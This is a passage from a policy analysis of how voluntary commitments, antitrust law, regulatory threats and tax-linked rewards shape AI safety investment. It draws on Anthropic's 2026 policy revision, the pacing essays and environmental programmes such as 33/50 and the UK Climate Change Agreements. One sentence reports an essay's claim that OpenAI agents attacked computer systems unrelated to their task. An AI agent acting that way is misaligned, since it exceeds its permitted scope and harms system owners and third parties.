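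Commitments improved the results where the risk was in the middle range. In the lower part of that range, teams that committed and punished those who broke their commitments became the most common. At higher risks, most teams worked safely without any agreement. Where the risk was low, most teams openly refused to commit and worked unsafely. Han and colleagues compared this with punishing all unsafe work, even by teams that had promised nothing. When punishment was effective and did little harm to the punisher, that rule also suppressed unsafe work at low risks, where working unsafely was better for the teams as a whole. The results were similar when an outside institution punished the teams.

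The punishing teams in the model made conditional commitments. They worked safely if their partner had also committed and unsafely if it hadn't, so a team gained no advantage over them by refusing to commit.

The result depends on several assumptions that may not hold for frontier AI, most importantly that somebody can detect a violation and punish it during the race. In the main example, the penalty cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, and no AI company has a lawful way to do that to a competitor. The researchers suggest damage to the cheat's reputation or legal contracts as substitutes. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheating remained. Neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the Accord of 2026 carries any penalty, so the model gives little reason to expect them to work.

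The model also includes only two teams at a time. The researchers expect the broad result to hold for larger groups, but they left agreements among several teams for future work.

In the model, the unsafe team loses its gains in a disaster, but nobody else is harmed. "Better for the teams together" therefore excludes the public, and unsafe work counts as socially desirable even with a 30% chance of disaster. If accidents also hurt bystanders, requiring safe work would be worthwhile at much lower risks, and the freedom to refuse a commitment would look less attractive.

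### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a useful test because its first version, from September 2023, contained an expensive promise that Anthropic made alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

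The promise was always partly conditional. The 2025 text allowed Anthropic to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, but Anthropic had to pay for the safeguards before it could seek this exception.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. It separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, and to have some of the reports reviewed externally. What remains of the pause is a commitment, in an appendix on competitors, to delay development if Anthropic believes both that it has a significant lead over them and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

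Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would fall behind and become less able to do useful safety research. When it announced the revision, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had been slow to act and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements without help from others. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead.

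This is more or less the reasoning in the payoff table. A company that would lose $70 million a year by spending alone decides to spend only under certain conditions. But Anthropic's conditional commitment is a weak one. It depends on how far ahead Anthropic thinks it is, rather than offering to pause if competitors do, and Anthropic also decides what counts as a significant lead or a significant risk.

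Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Time that the change was understandable but a bad sign for the world's readiness. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. A less charitable reading is that Anthropic dropped a promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive. The published documents fit both explanations, and the people involved may have had both reasons.

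In Fearon's terms, the old promise tied Anthropic's hands too loosely. Anthropic had announced it publicly, and the company's hiring and reputation depended on it to some extent. Yet the company changed the promise openly and, judging by its rapid revenue growth, suffered no obvious commercial harm, though some customers or recruits may have turned away.

### Proposals for mutual limits

Less than seven months later, Dario Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that OpenAI agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Under his plan, Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like employees have, whatever its competitors did. Other steps depend on other companies and governments. Frontier companies in democratic countries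 would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach terms with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that coordination would give developers time for safety work and let them keep their commercial advantage. In the payoff table, this corresponds to both companies' payoffs rising from 0 to 40. He also acknowledged that some of the most useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

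In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) also defends acting alone. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices put pressure on others. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

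If Amodei is right, the payoff table omits the staff and customers a developer gains from its safety spending. If those gains were worth more than $70 million a year, the developer would do better to spend regardless of what its competitor did, and the dilemma would disappear. The evidence for his claim is mostly his own account. He can point to the White House Accord, which recommended outside evaluation across the industry after Anthropic had promised it. But the Accord lets each company decide how much evaluation to do, and the 2026 revision suggests that Anthropic didn't expect the effect to be strong enough to support a pause.

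The November essay proposes a law with five main elements, including a limit on how quickly companies may use new models to build their successors. Anthropic also took some steps alone, including a training delay, reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), and a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026). The wait Anthropic is willing to accept alone is roughly a sixth to a quarter of the one it wants for everybody. Legislative proposals often start high, so this may overstate the difference, but companies rarely put numbers on both.

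On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that AI labs would agree on the limits together and would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew. So the proposal depends on both what other developers do and how well the safeguards work. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of AI progress when he has the power to slow it down. But if OpenAI slowed down alone, it would face the same −70 as any other developer.

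A shared limit also requires a shared measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and a lower score means better prediction. A single number is easier to write into an agreement than a phrase like "severe risk". But scores would be comparable only if companies used the same text and method. Companies could also make a model more capable through later training that barely changes its perplexity, so a limit might slow one kind of progress and shift spending to another.

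Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued against letting the AI industry regulate itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. A limit on everyone's progress could protect the leader's position even if the leader proposed it sincerely.

### What competition law allows

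Competition law exists partly to stop companies from making agreements that benefit them all but harm their customers. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by asking whether the agreement harms competition more than it helps it.

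A joint slowdown is legally risky because it resembles an agreement to limit output, and good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because competitors can't legally justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous.

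About a week after Amodei's first essay, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman and Musk had both responded favourably to the essay. Public approval of a competitor's idea isn't by itself an agreement, and companies may each decide to slow down for their own reasons. But a conditional commitment such as "We will delay if you delay" comes closer to an illegal agreement than an ordinary pledge does, because it is an offer. In other industries, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, has taken action against companies for invitations to collude that nobody accepted.

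AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep new competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose ways to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership.

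A company that wants both a law and an agreement may be sincere, since either could get it out of a prisoner's dilemma. But a company that wanted to shut out competitors might ask for the same things.

Most competition experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption. The most common view was that existing law can handle genuine safety cooperation but that official guidance would help. Before companies make an agreement, the Department of Justice can give its view in a business review letter, and the FTC can do so in an advisory opinion. One contributor warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that developers' incentives had already failed and that regulation would be better than any agreement among them. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't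 name the contributors or say how many there were, so the survey is only a rough guide to expert opinion.

Under current law, whether competitors can safely make an agreement depends largely on whether customers lose anything by it. Paying jointly for safety research, as developers do through the AI Safety Fund, carries little legal risk. Developing common tests also carries little risk if the companies don't discuss prices or release plans. An agreement that each company will spend at least 10% of its research compute on safety is less certain, because it leaves less compute for other work, but it would probably be easier to defend than a cap on capabilities or a common release date. An agreement on what to pay data workers could also be legally risky, since the law treats wage-fixing by employers much like price-fixing by sellers.

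American law generally lets competitors jointly ask the government for a rule that restricts all of them, even if they couldn't lawfully agree to the same restriction among themselves.

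## The threat of law: a reason to invest, or a law avoided

A company may accept an expensive voluntary commitment because it expects the alternative to be a law that costs even more. The prospect of such a law, called a regulatory threat, can make companies invest before any legislature has voted, but it also gives them a reason to promise just enough to prevent the law.

### What a company will pay to avoid a law

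Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, worked out how such a bargain depends on the chance of a law. In their model, a regulator and a polluting firm try to agree on a voluntary target. If they fail, a legislature imposes a target of its own with probability p. The firm accepts the voluntary target if

cost of the voluntary target ≤ p × cost of the legal target.

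The regulator accepts an agreement only if it is worth at least as much to society as an attempt to legislate, which might fail. Segerson and Miceli show that some target always satisfies both sides. Where the target falls between the two sides' limits depends on who has more bargaining power.

The same reasoning can be applied to AI with invented numbers. Suppose a government wants outside evaluators to test a developer's new model before release. Testing for q weeks costs the developer q² million dollars, because each further week gives competitors more time to catch up. Each week is worth $40 million to the public. Each week after the 20th would cost the developer more than it is worth to the public, so the government would propose a law requiring 20 weeks, which would cost the developer $400 million.

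If the law has a 25% chance of passing, its expected cost to the developer is $100 million, so the developer will volunteer for up to 10 weeks of testing. The law would bring benefits of $800 million at a cost of $400 million, so a 25% chance of it is worth $100 million to society. An agreement on 2.7 weeks of testing is worth the same, so the government would accept anything longer. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

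| Chance of a law | Shortest test the government accepts | Cost to the developer | Longest test the developer accepts | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10 weeks | $100 million | 17.3 weeks | $300 million |
| 50% | 5.9 weeks | $34 million | 14.1 weeks | $200 million |
| 25% | 2.7 weeks | $7 million | 10 weeks | $100 million |
| 1% | 0.1 weeks | $0.01 million | 2 weeks | $4 million |

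The most that the developer will promise approaches zero as the chance of a law does. At a 1% chance, a government with all the bargaining power gets two weeks of testing, and one with none gets less than a day. Bargaining power can matter as much as the threat. A government with strong bargaining power and a 25% chance of a law gets the same 10 weeks as one with weak bargaining power and a 75% chance.

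The government accepts such short tests partly because it counts the developer's savings as a benefit to society. With a 25% chance of a law requiring 20 weeks of testing, trying to legislate would produce five weeks on average, so anyone who cares mainly about preventing accidents should be unhappy with an agreement on 2.7 weeks.

A voluntary target may also be cheaper to meet than a legal one, since the company has more freedom to choose its methods. If rigid rules raised the cost of the 20 weeks required by law to $500 million, the developer would be willing to volunteer for all 20 weeks once the chance of a law reached 80%. Segerson and Miceli also found that a voluntary agreement can achieve the best level of protection when a law is likely enough, though this isn't guaranteed.

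### How companies can weaken the threat

So far the developer has taken the chance of a law as given. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), the firm acts first. The regulator has to put effort into getting a law passed, and it puts in less when there is less to gain from one.

Suppose the developer announces four weeks of testing before any negotiation. A 20-week law would then add $256 million of net benefit instead of $400 million. If the chance of the law falls in proportion, it drops from 25% to 16%. Without an agreement, the developer faces a 16% chance of paying $400 million and an 84% chance of paying only $16 million for the four weeks it promised. Its expected cost is about $77 million, so the early pledge reduces the longest test it will commit to from 10 weeks to 8.8.

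The result holds only if the government goes on to negotiate. Fleckinger and Glachant found that the firm's early action makes society better off if the government's only options are to legislate or do nothing. In a variant where the regulator could affect how strict a law was but not how likely it was, early action made no difference to social welfare.

Most voluntary agreements are also not legally binding, so a company can sign one and break it. In Glachant (2004), *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, the only punishment for doing so is a later law. A firm that cares little about later costs may therefore sign only to delay the law. In the testing example, suppose breaking a 10-week agreement would certainly bring in the 20-week law. The developer would keep the agreement only if a dollar at that later date were worth at least 25 cents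 to it today.

Lobbying weakens the punishment further. If the developer could spend $16 million on lobbying to reduce the legal requirement to eight weeks, and meeting that requirement would cost another $64 million, breaking the agreement would cost it at most $80 million. Even a very patient developer wouldn't spend $100 million on testing to avoid that. Glachant still found that an agreement firms might well break was sometimes better than legislation, because heavy lobbying would have weakened the law too.

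When a law threatens several companies, each would like the others to pay for avoiding it. Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. But *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that some firms still have a reason to take part when the target covers the whole industry. For example, suppose a law would cost each of six developers $100 million, and they could avoid it by spending $240 million between them. Three of them might pay $80 million each. If one dropped out, the other two would have to pay $120 million each, which is more than the law would cost them, so the agreement would collapse and all six would face the law. All three therefore stay, while the other three pay nothing.

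### The 33/50 Program

Economists have argued for years about whether an American programme on toxic chemicals made companies do more than they would have done anyway. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began writing to chief executives, asking them to reduce releases of 17 chemicals. It wanted national releases to fall from their 1988 level by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, and named the 33/50 Program after these targets. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) reports that roughly 1,300 companies joined, accounting for more than 60% of the 1988 releases. Participants didn't have to set a numerical target and could leave without penalty. The EPA rewarded them with certificates and favourable publicity.

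The EPA reported that releases had halved by 1994, a year early. But the companies could count reductions they had made between 1988 and 1991, before the programme existed. They also had to make some of the reductions under other rules, including the Montreal Protocol (a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer) and the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993 and found that joining the programme led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases. They concluded that companies had strong incentives to join, including public recognition and the chance to avoid future legal liabilities and the costs of complying with mandatory rules. Joining reduced the companies' current return on investment but improved their expected long-run profitability. The lower current return suggests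 that the companies spent money they would otherwise have kept, and few studies of voluntary programmes measure anything so close to additional investment.

Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied invited manufacturers from 19 industry groups and reached the opposite conclusion. (Madhu Khanna co-wrote the 1999 study.) They found that the programme may have attracted some of the worst polluters, but that releases fell because of a trend independent of the programme.

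In 2011 the same two researchers compared 2,034 individual plants belonging to 197 companies. All the companies had joined the programme, but only some of the plants had made commitments of their own. The plants with commitments did not reduce their releases more than the others. However, a company that joins has a reason to cut pollution at all its plants, including those without commitments. If companies did so, the comparison would miss some of the programme's effect.

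Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used data on individual plants, but they included plants whose parent companies had never joined. They found that participating plants reduced releases significantly faster, and that the effect looked weaker in company-level data. The program's estimated effect therefore seems to depend a good deal on which plants or companies serve as the comparison.

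### Selection bias

Choosing a comparison is difficult because companies that join a voluntary programme differ from companies that don't. Suppose companies in a programme cut their pollution by 40%, but would have cut it by 35% anyway because they had already ordered cleaner equipment. The programme reduced their pollution by only five percentage points. If companies outside the programme cut theirs by 10%, comparing the two groups would make the reduction look like 30 points. This error, called selection bias, can also hide a real effect, for example if the companies that join are the ones that find it hardest to pollute less.

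Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, describe a common way to reduce the bias. Researchers first use characteristics such as size and industry to estimate how likely each plant was to join. They match each plant that joined with one that was about as likely to join but didn't, and then compare how much pollution changed in the two groups:

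estimated effect = (change among plants that joined) − (change among matched plants that didn't).

Matching controls only for differences that the researchers can observe. Two plants may have the same size, age and products, while only one has a manager who already plans to clean it up.

A regulatory threat makes it even harder to compare firms inside and outside a programme, because a new law would apply to every firm. If both groups invest to prevent the law, they will look alike and the estimated effect will be zero, even though the threat caused the investment.

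This seems to have happened in metal finishing. *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2008) examined both a voluntary programme for the industry and the threat of regulation. Participants did not reduce emissions more than other firms at first, but they did in later years. The threat helped to explain the reductions in both groups.

Griffiths and fellow EPA economists found something similar in Ohio. In 2007 the state invited 100 of its biggest polluters to join a voluntary programme called the Tox-Minus Initiative, and 44 accepted. After the invitations, air emissions fell significantly at the invited plants, whether or not they joined. The state's recruitment material contained no threat, but managers who received a letter calling their plant one of the worst polluters in Ohio may still have inferred one. The biggest polluters probably also had the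 most room to improve, so the letter may explain only part of the fall.

Studies of 33/50 also suggest that pressure from regulators matters. Griffiths and colleagues cite research finding that firms regulators had already inspected were more likely to join and, after joining, to reduce their emissions.

Comparing AI companies that signed a commitment with those that didn't could therefore underestimate the effect of political pressure. If companies that never signed the White House commitments started red-teaming because of the prospect of legislation in 2023, their red-teaming would make it look as though the commitments had achieved nothing.

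### How large the effects have been

Richard Morgenstern and William Pizer compared case studies of voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan in their book *Reality Check*. According to an excerpt in *Resources* (2007), the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, the programmes' effects ranged from zero to 28%. The 33/50 programme had the largest effect, though the evidence on it is divided. The energy and climate programmes all had effects below 10%, typically closer to 5%.

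Stronger incentives helped only slightly. Climate Wise, an American programme, and a German industry declaration on global warming had the weakest incentives and the smallest effects. British and Danish agreements linked to energy taxes, along with a Japanese industry plan, had the strongest incentives and the largest effects among the energy programmes. The Japanese plan is the closest to Segerson and Miceli's model. Industry started it in 1997, just before the Kyoto climate negotiations, partly to avoid mandatory rules, and a possible carbon tax or emissions trading scheme remained one reason to comply. Its members were on track to meet their target, but an economic slowdown had made that easier.

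Incentives had a much larger effect on how many firms joined. Some programmes with strong incentives enrolled almost every eligible firm. High enrolment matters because a 5% reduction by a whole industry can achieve more than a 20% reduction by a tenth of it.

Morgenstern and Pizer concluded that voluntary programmes can be useful when a law lacks political support or would take a long time to introduce, but found it hard to recommend them "where there is a clear desire for major changes in behavior". An AI commitment that increased safety spending by 5% would fall well short of what most people worried about catastrophic risks want. The comparison is loose, though, because the percentages measure energy use and emissions, and energy prices had already given firms a reason to economise. A developer that has barely started outside testing could increase its spending on it several times over.

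### Whether pledges reduce the demand for law

In Segerson and Miceli's model, the agreement replaces the law. This is fine for the public if the agreement is strong enough, but companies would prefer a weak agreement that still prevents the law.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether firms can head off environmental regulation by setting up voluntary programmes. They ran experiments to see how voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can press for regulation, responded to such programmes. The Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, helped them study the activists.

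Relatively modest programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. This is perhaps unsurprising for voters, few of whom follow environmental policy closely, but activists and officials should be harder to satisfy. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined, which suggests that people are less likely to want an industry regulated when it has no obvious laggards.

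The experiments are good evidence that voluntary action can change how much regulation people want, because the researchers controlled what participants learned. They are weaker evidence about what happens to actual bills, since legislators hear from lobbyists, constituents and party leaders over many months, and an accident can change opinions in a day. People may also react differently to AI than to pollution.

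Corporate action could also increase support for a law. Dana and Nadler (2019) present this as a competing hypothesis in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, using practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. For example, once several large companies have adopted a practice, it is harder for the rest to argue that it is impossible or ruinously expensive. Companies that already pay for it may want a law that makes their competitors pay too.

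### The Accord and the blocked bill

On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, opponents blocked a bill that would have made AI safety reviews mandatory. The timing fits the worry about pre-emption. According to Basu, the Accord made industry self-regulation Washington's response to the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far. Those failures might otherwise have created strong pressure for a law. Legislators who opposed mandatory reviews could now point to an agreement signed by most of the best-known American developers. Their argument would probably have been even stronger if the whole industry had signed, since Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effect when every company took part.

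But the bill might have failed without the Accord. Trump vowed the same day not to "stifle" the technology, and he could have vetoed the bill. If mandatory reviews had almost no chance of becoming law, the Accord didn't prevent them, and the public gained a few promises from it. Showing that the Accord stopped the bill would require evidence that particular legislators changed their position because of it.

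Segerson and Miceli's model is consistent with the Accord's lack of figures and deadlines, since companies that expect no law will accept only a cheap commitment. A simpler explanation is that the Trump administration may never have wanted the companies to promise more. The regulator in the model, by contrast, wants the level of protection that is best for society and settles for less only because it has to. If the administration didn't want more, even a serious threat from Congress might not have produced a stronger Accord, because the government's negotiators would not have wanted to use that threat.

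The model also assumes that companies dislike the law. But a law that binds all competitors, such as the one Dario Amodei has proposed, is little threat to a company that wants it. The prospect of such a law mainly puts pressure on developers that would rather have no law, and their voluntary promises may be the weakest.

The best argument for the Accord is that voluntary practice can prepare the way for legislation. The forecaster Peter Wildeford made the general case in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, during the Paris summit of February 2025. Good rules are hard to write in advance for a technology that regulators barely understand, and bad ones can do a lot of damage. If companies try a practice first, legislators can see whether it works and what it costs. In his example, airlines adopted safety standards through their industry associations, and those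 standards later became the basis for federal aviation rules.

Companies promised safety frameworks in Seoul, and California now requires them from large developers. The Accord's steps could become law in a similar way, because a legislator who wanted to require outside audits could start from audits that companies had already carried out. The Accord mentions this possibility, but Basu calls the reference vague, and the Accord names no date or event that would lead to legislation.

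Voluntary practice can also have legal consequences before a legislature acts. When someone sues a company for negligence, courts often compare its conduct with what similar companies do. Wildeford points out that if most developers test their models in a certain way, a developer that doesn't could find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. This legal threat doesn't depend on Congress, and it can affect companies that never signed a commitment. But it works only after someone has been harmed, and it may discourage companies from setting a high standard that courts could later hold them to.

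Wildeford doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough. Aviation had decades to turn its practices into rules, but there may be less time with AI, and regulators can't learn from a disaster that nobody survives. He also noted that Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in 2025. In his view, voluntary commitments put pressure on companies only if governments and the public keep paying attention.

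A government could keep both the benefits of experiment and the threat of law by passing the law first and delaying its effect. For example, a statute could set a date after which 20 weeks of outside testing would be required, unless an independent auditor confirmed that the companies had kept a negotiated agreement. A company that broke the agreement would face a nearly certain law instead of a new debate about whether to have one. Companies could still lobby for repeal or a later date, but they would have to persuade the legislature to act, whereas at present they only need it to do nothing.

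## Rewards and deposits that are lost when targets are missed

A government that can't credibly threaten companies with a law can instead offer them something valuable, such as a tax discount, and take it away if they miss their targets. It can also ask for a deposit that a company gets back only if it meets its targets. In both cases, joining is still voluntary.

### How much a company must stand to lose

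As with any public promise, a company that considers only money will invest if p × L is greater than G, where p is the chance that others discover it hasn't invested, L is what it would then lose, and G is what it saves by not investing. L is hard to estimate for an ordinary promise because it is mostly damage to the company's reputation, but with a tax discount or a deposit, everyone knows roughly how large it is.

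A developer might spend $2 billion a year on research compute and promise to use 10% of it for safety. If it would have used 6% anyway, keeping the promise costs it an extra $80 million a year. The table shows how much the developer must stand to lose for the promise to be worth keeping.

| Chance that someone discovers a failure | The developer invests if it would lose more than |
|---|---|
| 90% | $89 million |
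| 50% | $160 million |
| 20% | $400 million |
| 5% | $1,600 million |

Any stake above $80 million would deter a failure that the developer openly admits, because the developer would be certain to lose the stake. The larger sums are needed to deter hidden failures, such as relabelling ordinary product work as safety work.

If the stake is a reward, it also has to persuade the developer to join. Suppose a government offers $100 million a year, the extra safety work costs $80 million, and a cheat has a 50% chance of being caught and losing the reward. An honest member gains $20 million, while a cheat skips the work and gains $50 million on average, so the developer will join and cheat. A reward of $200 million would solve this, but taxpayers would be paying far more than the safety work costs. Keeping the reward at $100 million and adding a $100 million fine for cheats who are caught would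 be cheaper. A cheat would then break even on average, while an honest member would still gain $20 million.

Some rewards are worth less than their stated value. A developer that loses a $1 billion government contract loses only the profit on it, and even less if it can sell the same computing capacity to someone else.

An all-or-nothing stake also gives a developer no reason to spend more once the target is out of reach, as when it has reached only 7% by November and can't get to 10% by the end of the year. A charge for each missing percentage point would preserve the incentive to keep spending. Each point missed saves this developer $20 million, so with a 50% chance of detection the charge would have to exceed $40 million per point.

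### The UK Climate Change Agreements

The UK has tied a tax discount to energy targets since 2001. Businesses pay the Climate Change Levy, a tax on the energy they use. A firm in an eligible industry can get a large discount on the levy by signing a Climate Change Agreement. The agreement sets the firm a target for energy efficiency or carbon emissions. The maximum discount on electricity is now 92%, according to the Environment Agency's *Climate change agreements* (2025).

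Industry associations first negotiate sector-wide targets with the government. Each operator then signs its own agreement, with a target based on its sector's. Most of these targets are relative to output, measured for example in kilowatt-hours per tonne of product, so an operator can use more energy in total and still meet its target if its output grows fast enough.

Data centres weren't eligible at first, because the original rules admitted only plants whose industrial pollution the government already regulated. Data centres use a lot of electricity but pollute little on site. The government began to admit cleaner energy-intensive industries in 2006, and data centres joined in 2014 through an agreement negotiated by techUK, the technology industry's trade association. At a levy of 0.8 pence per kilowatt-hour, the 92% discount saves a data centre that draws a constant 100 megawatts about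 £6.4 million a year. That saving is useful but small compared with the cost of the data centre's chips.

An operator that misses its target can keep the discount by paying a buy-out fee for every tonne of carbon dioxide above the target. The fee was £12 a tonne in the first target periods and rose to £25 by 2024. An operator that doesn't pay loses the discount, according to the UK government's *Managing your climate change agreement*, which also provides for audits and fines.

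The buy-out fee makes the stake much smaller than it first appears. An operator may have a discount worth millions, but the threat of losing it mainly ensures that the operator pays the fee, which is only £25 for each tonne over the target. The operator will cut a tonne if doing so costs £20, and pay the fee if it costs £40.

Of the 3,239 agreements whose operators reported on time, 54.5% missed their 2024 targets, by an average of 1,257 tonnes, which would cost £31,425 to buy out. Operators paid £40.2 million in fees by the deadline. For comparison, the Energy Advice Hub's *Government reveals details of new 6 year climate change agreements scheme* reports that the government expects the discount to be worth around £310 million a year later in the decade.

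Yet participants together reduced emissions by 23% relative to 2018, after adjusting for changes in output. Meeting every target exactly would have reduced them by 9.7%. Some operators far exceeded their targets, and a single agreement accounted for about 12% of the total surplus. The Environment Agency doesn't estimate how much of the reduction the agreements caused.

A new version of the scheme began in January 2026. It sets a target for each facility, so an operator can no longer offset a bad result at one site with a good one at another. It also links the buy-out fee to the levy rate.

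### Lenient targets

The agreements probably saved less energy in their early years than the full levy would have. *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) compared plants that paid the full levy with plants in the agreements, which then paid only 20% of it. The full levy added about 15% to a typical business's energy bill, and the discounted levy added about 3%.

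Comparing plants that joined with those that didn't would have been misleading, because the plants that joined were older, larger and more energy-intensive. The researchers therefore used the eligibility rules. For example, a factory making glass containers could join but one recycling them couldn't, although both used a lot of energy. Eligible and ineligible plants had followed similar trends before the levy, so a difference that appeared afterwards was probably due to the levy.

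Plants paying the full levy cut their electricity use by an estimated 22.6% relative to plants in the agreements, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 44%. Paying the full levy had no statistically significant effect on jobs, revenue or plant closures. The risk of such effects had been the main argument for the discount.

The targets could have made up for the weaker tax, but they seem to have been too easy:

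- The agreements were meant to improve energy efficiency by 11% between 2000 and 2010. The government had forecast an improvement of 4.8% without them, but other forecasts put it at 9.5% or more.
- Sectors could choose their own baseline year, and more than two thirds chose one before 2000. They could then count savings they had made before the scheme existed.
- A plant that missed its target kept the discount if its sector as a whole had succeeded. About 250 agreements benefited from this rule in 2004.

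By 2002 participants were already reporting almost twice the carbon savings that the government wanted by 2010, though a collapse in steel production explained much of this. An earlier evaluation by Paul Ekins and Ben Etheridge concluded that the agreements saved more carbon than the full tax would have, because negotiating targets made managers notice cheap ways to save energy. Martin and colleagues point out that this conclusion depends on whether the official savings were real or came from a pessimistic forecast.

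The study compares the agreements with a higher tax, not with having no policy, so it doesn't show that they achieved nothing. But it does show how a reward can reduce investment. The government gave up most of a tax that worked in exchange for targets that many firms would have met anyway. The same could happen in AI if governments excused developers from an effective rule in return for a nominal commitment.

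### Sweden's energy-efficiency programme

Sweden asked companies for specific actions as well as results. Its programme for energy-intensive industry, known as PFE, began in 2005 and exempted members from a tax of €0.50 per megawatt-hour of electricity. In return, a company had two years to audit its energy use and introduce a certified energy management system (Stenqvist and Nilsson, 2012, *Energy efficiency in energy-intensive industries*). It then had three years to make every electricity-saving investment it had listed that would pay for itself in less than three years.

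A company that broke the rules risked having to repay the tax for the whole period, so the amount it could lose grew over time. A company using one terawatt-hour a year saved €500,000 annually and could lose €2.5 million by the end of the fifth year. But when a company can lose only future rewards, the amount at risk shrinks as the programme nears its end.

Members reported saving 1,450 gigawatt-hours a year. Stenqvist and Nilsson estimated that the programme accounted for 689 to 1,015 of these, and that the tax would have saved only about 375. Their estimate relies partly on companies' own accounts of how they found each measure. Companies said they had already known about the measures that produced 32% of the savings from technical and operational changes, and had learned from the audits about the measures that produced another 43%.

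The Swedish National Audit Office's *Energy efficiency in industry* (2013), however, found that energy use fell no more among members than in energy-intensive industries outside the programme, though it warned that the groups weren't fully comparable. In the programme's first five years, members spent about 708 million kronor on it and received about 750 million in tax relief, so the state in effect paid for everything, including investments that were profitable without the relief.

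The auditors also found weak checks on whether the reported savings were real, and it was unclear whether a company would be expelled for saving far too little. Repaying five years of tax is a strong penalty, but it deters few companies if they don't expect it to be enforced.

### What governments could offer AI companies

Governments can offer rewards other than a tax discount. They also buy AI, pay for computing, control land and permits, and decide who is liable for accidents. They already attach conditions to some of these, though often for industrial policy. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, from a group of technology companies, investors, academics and civil-society organisations, describes examples up to 2025.

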